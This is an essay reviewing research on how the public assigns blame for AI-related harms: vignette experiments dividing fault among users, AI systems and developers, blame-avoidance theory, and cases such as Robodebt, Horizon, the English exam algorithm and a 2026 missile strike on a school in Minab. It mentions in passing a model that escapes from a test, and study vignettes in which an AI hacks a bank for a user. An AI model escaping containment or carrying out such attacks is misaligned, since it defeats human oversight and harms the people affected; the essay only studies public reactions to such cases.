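In an office, the human may be blamed more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read that a team of two at a bank had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants, but not which member had made the mistake. For some participants the team was two people, and for others it was a person and an AI system. Participants used a slider to divide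 responsibility between the two members.

Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI. When they judged somebody else's team, having an AI partner raised the human's share from about 51 to 65 if the team had falsified clients' finances, and from about 54 to 65 if it had only mixed up file numbers, so the severity of the mistake hardly mattered. People also took more responsibility themselves when they imagined being the AI's partner.

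Nyilasy and colleagues attribute a little under half of the effect in that experiment to perceived autonomy, since participants thought the human had been freer to act than the AI. The researchers measured this belief but did not vary it, so they cannot be sure it caused the blame, but their explanation is consistent with Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, which did vary autonomy.

The slider made participants divide blame between the AI and its human colleague, so they could not blame the managers who had introduced the software or the company that had sold it. People might blame a loan officer much less if they could also blame a chief executive who had cut the checking staff.

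Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame machines less, probably because the machines had different amounts of freedom to act. Meier and colleagues described machines that acted independently, while Nyilasy and colleagues described an AI working with an employee. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, and one in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same farming decision.

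The amount of freedom also differs between kinds of AI incident. A model that escapes from a test has acted without a user, so the model and its developer are the obvious ones to blame. A medical tool that advises a doctor leaves the final decision to the doctor, who may take much of the blame for a flaw in the software.

### What the user intended and what the developer knew

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment added the developer. Of the five experiments, it most resembles a public inquiry, because the story included investigators' findings about the company's safety testing. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money and went shopping while the AI worked, and the developer had tested too little to catch the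 problem. After exclusions, the analysis included 159 participants, about half for each version.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, when the user ordered the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Ability to foresee the harm, when the user ordered the hack | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| Blame, when the user asked only for money | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Ability to foresee the harm, when the user asked only for money | 25 | 61 | 62 |

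When the user, Brown, ordered the hack, participants blamed him most, but they put the developer only 10 points behind him and thought it had been better able to foresee the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a developer to know what its product can do, while a criminal may not know whether the instruction will work. A company that blames an AI-assisted attack on the attacker may therefore persuade few people if its own tests had revealed the danger.

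When Brown asked only for money, the developer received more blame than anyone else, including the AI that had robbed the bank. Adding a developer also lowered Brown's own blame, from 50 points in the second experiment to 36 here, even though the new story made Brown look careless. The AI's blame rating did not change significantly.

The developer had done something wrong in both versions. No one read about a developer that tested thoroughly and missed a flaw, so the experiment didn't measure how much blame a careful company would receive. Meier and colleagues' results suggest it would receive less, since blame in their studies followed rule-breaking. If so, developers have some reason to test well even when testing can't catch everything, provided the public finds out how well they tested.

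The stories also gave participants the findings that investigations had confirmed, and described the developer's tests and Brown's exact words. After a real incident, the company may control most of the evidence, and an inquiry may take years to publish it. Voters at the next election might have only the company's account, the victims' account and what politicians said about both.

### When the law leaves the machine out

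People can blame an AI system, but they cannot sue it or vote it out. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that blame goes when the machine is no longer an option. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases:

- a fake kidnapping, in which scammers cloned a voice;
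- a weight-loss plan that an AI wrote for somebody's friend, and which harmed the friend;
- an unpublished manuscript that leaked through an AI system;
- an AI system that deleted a business's data.

The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI's deployer and the AI. Thirty-six per cent of them gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in about 40 per cent of verdicts on the manuscript and 37 per cent on the lost data, two scenarios in which the deployer had helped cause the harm. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where the deployer had contributed nothing, the figures were 16 and 10 per cent. So jurors were not blaming the AI only because they had no company to blame.

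Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started from the same verdict on the manuscript: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One moved all 15 points to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third gave the victim 25, the deployer 30 and the user 45, so the deployer had less fault than before.

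In 73 per cent of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its fault shifted to the victim or the user. This figure counts every outcome except a full transfer to the deployer, so it includes jurors who only kept the remaining parties' shares in the same proportions. Nguyen and colleagues also counted the verdicts in which the victim's or user's share grew by more than this scaling would explain, and found 27 per cent. The lower figure is the better measure of people turning against the victim or user, while the higher one shows how seldom a deployer takes on all of the AI's blame.

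Victims also received considerable blame. In the weight-loss case, jurors on average assigned 64 per cent of the fault to the victim, and one explained that the man had ignored advice to see a doctor. The researchers compare the leaking of blame to the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the excessive responsibility that falls on the human operator nearest to a machine.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simple account of blameworthiness. They asked jurors whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, a party with more of these features received at least as much fault as one with fewer in 84 per cent of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced 58 per cent.

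The financial consequences of a verdict had less influence. In the last stage, some jurors learned of legal rules with thresholds, such as one that gives nothing to victims who bear half the fault. An on-screen calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned rules without thresholds. Across all the rules, verdicts shifted by an estimated 4 percentage points or so in the victim's favour, which was barely statistically significant.

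This is some evidence against the idea that people blame AI companies because they are rich. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans on real juries, which found no support for a simple version of that idea, although jurors did hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. People could still blame a company more if they think it risked their safety to make money. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the developer, Brown, received no more blame for rushing a product to market than for neglecting its tests, but Brown's conduct also differed between the two stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of motive.

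### What a list of suspects leaves out

How much blame people assign to someone depends on who else is named. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment, the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the model 70, and Brown's rating fell to 28, from 50 in the second experiment. He had done nothing different, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100, so naming more suspects apparently made him look less important.

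A question that records only first choices can also mislead. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 1,000 US adults to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made with AI. Only 12 per cent gave first place to the platform that carried the content, but about 32 per cent put it second, 34 per cent third and 21 per cent last. Its average position was 2.6 out of 4, close to the 2.5 that random ranking would produce. Americans seldom see the platform as the main culprit, but nearly half put it in the top two, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

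The same could be true of the 8 per cent of Britons who named government first in YouGov's poll. People who chose the AI company could not say whether they thought ministers came a close second or had nothing to do with it, so the results count both views the same way.

Most of the experiments did not include government among the parties people could blame. Carro and Lagnado asked about users, AI systems and developers, and Nguyen and colleagues about victims, users, deployers and AI systems. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans who ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself. One of their examples was a restaurant's chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours.

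Hou and colleagues mainly tested whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's opinions. Participants answered similar questions before and after reading several pages about AI. Whether the pages described AI in humanlike terms made little difference to whom they held responsible. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that calling an AI system "rogue" would lead people to blame its developer less, though one reading session cannot show the effect of years of such language.

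A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe, but their rankings of the user and the developer stayed about the same. Alarming news might increase support for regulation without changing whom people blame for a particular harm. But the questions used scenarios unrelated to the articles, and coverage of a real incident would name a company.

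### Faulting a government that let it happen

A person can think that a company caused a disaster and that the government should have stopped it. The three features that predicted fault among Nguyen and colleagues' jurors suggest how such a person might judge the government. Governments seldom directly cause a private product to fail, which may be why so few people name them first. People can judge separately whether the government had a duty to prevent the failure and whether it had the capacity to do so.

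Many people already think the government has a duty to control AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The US government's capacity to do so is less obvious, since voluntary testing gives it no power to block a release, but voters could blame the president for choosing to keep testing voluntary.

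In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. A teacher in Utah complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the administration would let AI companies do whatever they wanted. Someone could make that criticism without believing that the president caused any harm, and an incident would provide a concrete example. But few Americans thought either party would handle AI better, so voters who share her view may see no reason to switch.

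Britons have similar doubts. Diffusion.Au surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,774 adults for its *UK AI Compass*, and 80 per cent said they did not trust the government to manage AI. That is ten times the share who told YouGov that government or regulators were most responsible for the break-ins, but YouGov asked who was most responsible for a particular kind of incident, while Diffusion.Au asked about trust in the government's ability to manage AI in general.

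That lack of confidence could affect whom people blame after an incident. Graham and Singh argue that people reason from what they already believe about a government's competence. If so, those who distrust the government will be more likely to conclude that better policy would have prevented the harm. But a group as large as 80 per cent must include many people who would distrust any government on this subject. They might blame ministers after an incident and still see no point in electing the opposition.

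*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026) reports a survey of 705 people about discrimination by a company's AI system. Respondents' judgements about the company's intent, accountability and negligence led to anger and empathy, which predicted both forgiveness of the company and demand for regulation. The public could therefore forgive an AI company within months and still want the law to change, so politicians would remain under pressure after the company had recovered.

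None of these studies asked people how they would vote. Most of the votes a government loses may come from people who mainly blame someone else. Suppose that 40 of every 100 voters backed the governing party at the last election, and that an AI company's product then kills many people. Two of the 40 blame the government most, and one of them stops voting for the party. Another 16 blame the company most but think the government should have prevented the deaths, and two of them stop voting for the party. The party loses three votes, two of them from people whom a poll like YouGov's would count as blaming the company.

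How many voters would desert the government is unknown. A better test would describe the same incident to three randomly chosen groups of voters. One group would be told that the government had refused to regulate, another that it had tried and failed, and the third that it had the power to stop the release and did not use it. All three would then be asked whom they blamed and how they meant to vote. Comparing their answers would show whether voters punish a government for its own part in the harm or only become angrier with the company.

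The experiments also leave out some of the incidents that matter most to governments, such as gradual job losses and harm from a government's own system. If benefits software wrongly accused people of fraud, the caseworker who followed its advice would be in the position of the loan officer in Nyilasy and colleagues' study. People might still blame the caseworker or the firm that built the software, but ministers could not say that the harm was a private company's affair.

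## Can politicians shift blame to an agency, a contractor or an algorithm?

When a government's own AI system harms people, ministers can still say that an agency ran it badly, a contractor built it badly, or the software did something nobody expected. Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for everything officials do to keep blame away from themselves. Officials can start long before anything goes wrong, by arranging for somebody else to make an unpopular decision.

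### Why officials give decisions away

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Suppose software for checking welfare claims saves 10 million taxpayers $10 each and wrongly takes $5,000 from each of 20,000 claimants. Gains and losses both total $100 million, but hardly any taxpayers will notice $10, while the claimants will remember who took their money. A politician who expects this will want the savings but not responsibility for the decision.

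Weaver listed eight ways to avoid blame. Politicians can pass the buck by leaving a decision to somebody else in advance, or find a scapegoat once the damage is public. They can also tie their own hands, so that they seem to have no choice. A minister can use an automated system in all three ways, by leaving decisions to it, blaming it when it fails, and telling an angry claimant that the computer applies the same rule to everybody.

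Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) treats blame as the belief that somebody suffered an avoidable harm, combined with the belief that a particular person or body was responsible for it. Agency strategies, in Hood's terms, try to shape the second belief by settling beforehand who is formally in charge. A government might give the approval of medical software to an independent regulator, or hire a company to run its benefits system. Presentational strategies use argument and timing, as when officials deny the harm, play it down or offer an excuse. Policy strategies change what the government does so that there is less to criticise. For example, an official who follows a fixed procedure or a computer's score in every case makes no personal judgement that anyone can call wrong.

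*Testing Times* (Hood and colleagues, 2009), a study of two British exam failures, also sets out the idea of a staged retreat. Officials under attack first deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and admit responsibility only when no other defence is left.

### Delegating to people and firms

Delegating a decision can shift blame in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. One member could divide some money fairly, divide it in favour of themselves and a second member, or let the second member choose between the two splits. The other two could then pay to punish them. When the first member delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the other two mainly punished the second.

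A more realistic test found less evidence that politicians can shift blame. In an online experiment, James, Jilke, Petersen and Van de Walle (*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, 2016) gave 1,000 people a description of badly maintained streets in England and varied what they read about who managed the work. People told that local politicians managed it blamed the politicians more than people told nothing about who managed it. People told that a private firm managed it under contract were not clearly different from either group in how much they blamed the politicians.

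The delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's game could choose freely, and nobody could overrule the decision. A council, by contrast, chooses its contractor, pays it and can dismiss it, so people who are angry with the firm can also blame the council for hiring it. The street experiment also suggests that being visibly in charge hurts politicians more than hiring a firm protects them. Few people know who mends their roads, so a contract may give no further protection to a politician who stays quiet. Ministers who have never claimed to run an AI system are in much the same position until a journalist reveals who approved it.

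### Following an algorithm's advice

Software differs from a contractor because it can advise an official on every case. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, quotes the legal scholar Surden, who imagined a judge releasing a defendant whom a computer had scored as high risk. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics will point to the score the judge ignored, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it as justification. If the public thinks this way, officials are safest when they follow the software, even if they doubt it.

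Ozer and colleagues tested this with a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunken accident. Only the advice varied. Some people read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had followed a recommendation of probation, or overruled a recommendation of prison, from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The 2,765 participants, from two representative samples of Americans, rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

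Consulting the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. A judge who followed its advice received more blame than one who decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, and a judge who overruled it received more by 6 per cent. Whether the advice came from the software, the probation officer or both made no significant difference. People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. The advice also had no effect on how likely people were to vote for the judge.

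These effects were small. When Ozer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 1,423 people in March 2022, the effects were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference to blame either way. That still contradicts Surden's prediction, which requires a clear drop in blame for the obedient judge.

The repeat experiment also looked at why the software might not protect judges from blame. Many people thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgement, and these people blamed the judge more. One participant wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that this belief accounted for about 66 per cent of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, though they warn that the estimate is not very robust. When the judge overruled the software, the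 people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted experts least. Most of the sample trusted experts too little to hold the decision against the judge.

The experiment is a limited guide to how people would blame ministers. Only about 40 per cent of participants in the second study passed its attention check, and the analysis left out the rest. People who skim the news may be more willing to accept an excuse. A judge has a personal duty to decide each case, whereas a minister who buys a system that processes a million claims is much further from any one mistake. Nobody in the story argued about blame, but after a real failure the minister, the agency and the supplier all would.

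Officials may rely on algorithms even if this doesn't shift the blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation from the software made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect some of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If so, they are probably wrong about how the public would react, but the expectation still affects their decisions.

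### Making a scapegoat of the machine

Politicians may be more successful at shifting blame to software if people see it as something like a person. In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center selected only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians to receive its first COVID-19 vaccines, though residents were treating patients on the front line. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* opens with this case and reports three studies of whether such an excuse works.

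In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had, such as whether it could plan or feel emotions. For each extra point on the seven-point mind scale, they gave the AI about 4 more percentage points of responsibility and the company about 3 fewer. The shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly.

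In the second study, some of the 163 participants read a description that made the AI seem human, as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. People blamed this version of the AI more, but they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government any less. This time participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the others less.

Joo's third study, with 101 participants, went back to dividing 100 per cent of the blame among the parties. The company's share fell again when the AI had a name and played the guitar. But the results were only just significant (p = 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company), and Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Neither result would be significant under an ordinary two-sided test. The company still received more blame than the AI in every study.

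So the company's blame fell only when the shares of blame had to add up to a fixed total, and the government's did not fall even then. Joo suggests that the public sees a government's duty to oversee AI as too clear for it to disown what the system does. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a vignette experiment that supports this view. Citizens thought it more legitimate for people than for AI systems to answer for public-sector AI, and preferred the officials who operate a system to the developers who build it. A minister who sends a supplier to explain a failure may therefore satisfy fewer people than one who sends the head of the department.

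None of these participants had lost money, a job or a university place, and none had an election coming. The best evidence on how people assign blame under those conditions comes from cases where governments' automated systems failed.

### Four failed systems and the elections that followed

Of these four systems, one was a method of averaging, one was accounting software, and two were statistical models that scored or graded people. None was an AI model of the kind now in use, but they are the closest precedents because in each case officials relied on a computer's output against people who said it was wrong.

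| System | First public criticism | When the official defence collapsed | Next general election | Main governing party's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit checks | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | December 2020 | March 2021 | 33 to 34; stayed in office |
| Australia's Robodebt | Press reports, from late 2016 | November 2019 | May 2022 | 77 to 58 (Liberal–National Coalition); lost office |
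| England's exam-grading model | August 2020 | Four days later | July 2024 | 365 to 121; lost office |
| Post Office Horizon | *Computer Weekly*, 2009 | December 2019 | July 2024 | 365 to 121; lost office |

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of any of these scandals on votes. Three of the four governments lost seats, but the details of the cases do not support attributing those losses to the scandals.

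The Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. It demanded back whole years of payments over small errors, such as a missing signature, and left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described how the model that picked claims for checking gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, the parliament that had passed the strict law, and the courts that had upheld it.

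The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but an election was already due in March and the ministers stayed on as caretakers until then, so resigning had very little effect on most of them. Eric Wiebes, who had earlier been responsible for the tax authority, left the government at once. Lodewijk Asscher stepped down as leader of the Labour Party, by then in opposition, because he had been social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017. Voters who wanted to punish the parties responsible would have had to rule out much of the opposition too.

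Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again and gained a seat. The four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78, while the Socialists fell from 14 to 9, although one of their members had done much to expose the scandal. The pandemic dominated the campaign. The scandal also had few direct victims compared with the number of votes needed to win a seat. Officials estimated at the time that it had harmed about 26,000 parents, and a seat took about 70,000 votes, so the scandal could have cost the government seats only by angering people it had not harmed.

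Pieter Omtzigt, the other member of parliament who had pursued the affair, belonged to a governing party, the Christian Democrats. He later left to found his own party, which won 20 seats in November 2023. Some Dutch voters evidently rewarded him for exposing the failure, but the party lost all its seats two years later.

Robodebt harmed far more people. From 2016, Australia's government compared welfare payments with tax records and assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system counted that average as income they had earned while on benefits and sent them a debt notice. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people in this way. That was over 2 per cent of the electorate, enough to decide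 a close election if many of them had changed their vote.

Australian voters had two chances to punish the government for Robodebt. By the election of May 2019, newspapers had been reporting wrong debts for more than two years, but ministers still insisted that the scheme was lawful, and the Liberal–National Coalition won a slightly larger share of the vote than before. The government gave up the method that November, after a court challenge, and promised refunds the next year. In May 2022 it lost office to Labor, which had promised a royal commission into the scheme. That result fits the idea that voters wait for responsibility to become clear, but the cost of living, climate policy and the unpopularity of Prime Minister Scott Morrison could also explain it, and national vote totals are not enough to separate these explanations.

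The royal commission reported in July 2023, seven years after the scheme began, and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison, the minister who first proposed the scheme, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied. Two other ministers who had run the scheme left parliament that year. Labor won Alan Tudge's seat of Aston in April with a swing of about 6 points. In Fadden, Stuart Robert's former seat, people voted only eight days after the commission published its criticism of him, and his party's vote rose by almost 3 points. By-elections depend heavily on local matters and candidates, and neither former minister was on the ballot for voters to punish.

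England's exam-grading model failed much faster. After the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used a model to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. The model relied on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a weak school could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done. On 13 August 2020 it lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades. Pupils could see the harm that morning, and university places depended on the grades. By 17 August the government had dropped the model.

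The head of Ofqual then resigned and Prime Minister Boris Johnson removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, stayed for another year. Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades, though the model had done what its designers intended. Ofqual did not accept the blame quietly, and its chair told a parliamentary committee that it had originally advised holding exams. By the 2024 general election the Conservatives had changed prime minister twice and few people can have been voting about the grades, so the loss of office in the table is almost no evidence of whether voters blamed the party for them.

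Scotland had the same failure a few days earlier and offers a quicker electoral test. Its education secretary, John Swinney, apologised, restored the teachers' grades and survived a vote of no confidence. The Scottish National Party gained a seat in the election nine months later, and Swinney became first minister in 2024. Both governments corrected the grades within a week or so, before the victims had to vote, and this may have helped them more than any excuse.

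The Post Office scandal lasted longest. From 1999, the state-owned company prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches, because Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, reported that money was missing. Some went to prison. Journalists questioned the software in 2009, but their reports had little effect on the next three general elections. The High Court did not rule that Horizon had contained serious bugs until 16 December 2019, four days after the fourth election. Most people began to care about the case only in January 2024, when a television drama told the victims' story.

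Public anger over the Horizon scandal fell mainly on the Post Office, its former chief executive, Paula Vennells, and Fujitsu. No minister lost office over it. Labour won the 2024 election despite having governed for most of the years of prosecutions. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, who as postal minister had at first refused to meet the victims' campaigner, Alan Bates, faced perhaps the most criticism of any politician in January 2024. Six months later his party won 72 seats, its best result in a century.

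A long delay before the public learns of a failure evidently protects politicians better than blaming an algorithm does. By the time the public learned what Horizon had done, ministers from three parties had been responsible for the Post Office, and any voter could blame one from a party they disliked. The exam model failed within days under a single minister, and the government could blame the regulator and the algorithm only after it had backed down.

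### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children; some other counts are higher. US forces were choosing and planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

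Critics suspected the AI within days. An AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), attributes the targeting error to a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude". But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the site was probably on a target list the military had built up over decades, because it had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. They also said analysts had either missed the new walls and separate entrance in satellite images or failed to record them. An internet search could have revealed the school.

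Later reporting put some of the blame back on the software. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody had updated the main targeting database. Officials familiar with the inquiry also described rushed decisions and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If both accounts are right, the error was human, and the software passed it on faster than other people could check it.

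The Trump administration could have blamed an algorithm for the strike but did not. The president first accused Iran, according to Futurism. In late June he said that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, as the Associated Press reported in the South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026), although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. He disputed who had caused the deaths but not the deaths themselves, which is the second stage of the retreat that Hood and colleagues described. Blaming Maven would have meant giving up that position, because a government that says its software chose the wrong target admits that it fired the missile.

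It was mostly the administration's opponents who brought up AI, and they thought its use made the charge worse. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how far the military had used AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. Their reaction resembled that of the people in Ozer and colleagues' experiment who thought the judge should not have left so much to the machine.

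The contractors could not settle the matter either. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part the model had played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). A supplier cannot clear itself or accept the blame on its customer's behalf if it cannot see how the customer used its model.

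In mid-March, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,595 adult US citizens whether the United States was responsible for the missile strike, without mentioning AI. Forty-six per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 37 per cent were not sure. In the same poll, 56 per cent disapproved of Trump's job performance, so everyone who held the United States responsible may already have disapproved of him.

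O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance both acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican defeats in the midterm elections. In a survey for the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, 56 per cent of Americans, and 45 per cent of Republicans, said the war affected whom they supported at least somewhat. Neither source separates the effect of the deaths in Minab from that of the rest of the war. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, three weeks after the election, so Americans voted without an official account of who or what had picked the school.

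## What happens to companies and their regulators after a disaster?

Voters can vote against a government they blame for a failed system, but they cannot vote out an AI company, so they mostly have to demand stricter rules to punish the industry.

### Scandal and the demand for regulation

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news about a corporate scandal raises support for regulation. In early 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. That spring, about 17,500 of them read one randomly chosen article. Five of the articles described a real scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or Deutsche Bank in Germany. One gave only the facts, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one described the close ties between banks and regulators, and one told a victim's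 story. The comparison group read ordinary business news about a retailer.

Participants then said how much they agreed with six statements, for example that bank executives whose excessive risks endanger the economy should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for regulation. Each of the five scandal articles raised the score by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Flattering news about a bank had no significant effect.

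In the autumn, Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test with different scandals, and the effect fell to 0.06 points. Only Australia and France showed a significant effect both times. Switzerland showed no significant effect either time, perhaps because the Swiss trust their banks more. On a nine-point scale of trust in big banks, the most common answer was 5 in Switzerland and 1 in the other five countries.

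These effects are small, and the researchers measured them right after participants had read a single article. A real scandal can fill the news for weeks, which might change opinions more. Some participants had probably also heard of these scandals already, so the article would have changed their opinions less.

Neither the party comments nor the victim's story made much difference to the effect. People's views on regulating banks were also less partisan than their views of a president. Culpepper and Lee's *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* found no significant relationship in Australia between people's party and their preferences on financial regulation. The scandal articles worked by making readers angry, according to the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

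Culpepper and Lee have since made a broader argument in their book *Billionaire Backlash*, which they discussed with Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). Big companies usually get the rules they want because they follow legislation in detail and most voters do not. Culpepper and Lee think a scandal can change this by drawing on what V. O. Key called latent opinion, discontent that politicians do not see in ordinary polls. People hear the same story at once, a complicated subject becomes simple, and they get angry. For the rules to change, someone must then have a proposal ready and persist until it passes.

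Culpepper and Lee's main example is the Dodd–Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. That April, a Senate committee led by Carl Levin questioned executives of Goldman Sachs about emails in which staff called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". Republicans had been blocking the reform, but they did not want to defend Goldman on television and gave way within days. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, they argue that the hearings gave journalists a clear story, with Goldman and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as the face of finance.

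In California, voters could act more directly. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was collecting signatures for a referendum on data privacy when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. State legislators expected the measure to pass, so in 2018 they enacted their own law, which they could amend later. After companies began to weaken that law, Mactaggart put a stricter measure to voters in 2020. It allowed only amendments that strengthened it, and it passed with about 56 per cent of the vote. Technology companies responded by promoting weaker laws in other states, and Culpepper says that Amazon wrote Virginia's.

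Some scandals changed little. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning media attributed the collapse to weak regulation and right-leaning media to Bankman-Fried's character, and their audiences tended to adopt those explanations. Reports that the oil company Exxon had long known about climate change made Europeans in an experiment want more climate regulation, but in the United States they had this effect only on Democrats.

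Lee told Grossmann that the average effect on regulation across all scandals might be small and perhaps not even positive. The book therefore shows that a scandal can lead to regulation, but not how often this happens.

Culpepper nevertheless predicts "big AI regulation" after an AI disaster or a financial crash caused by overinvestment in AI. Most voters on both the left and the right already want AI companies regulated, while their leaders hesitate, so a scandal could activate widespread latent support for regulation. AI is also less partisan than climate change. But FTX, like AI, was new and poorly understood, and the public still divided over what its collapse meant.

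### Banks, an oil well, a nuclear plant and an airliner

Four disasters between 2008 and 2019 show what happened to companies, regulators and governments when the harm was much greater than in most scandals.

| Disaster | Main targets of blame | The company | The regulator | The incumbent | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis, United States, 2008 | Banks, then regulators and the government | Lehman Brothers went bankrupt; the government rescued others; Goldman Sachs paid $550 million to settle a fraud case | Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision | Republicans lost the White House in 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, which Congress loosened in 2018 |
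| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | BP, then the federal response | The chief executive left; BP paid more than $60 billion in all and survived | The government split up the Minerals Management Service | Democrats lost the House of Representatives that November, mainly over other issues | Stricter drilling rules from the government; no major safety law from Congress |
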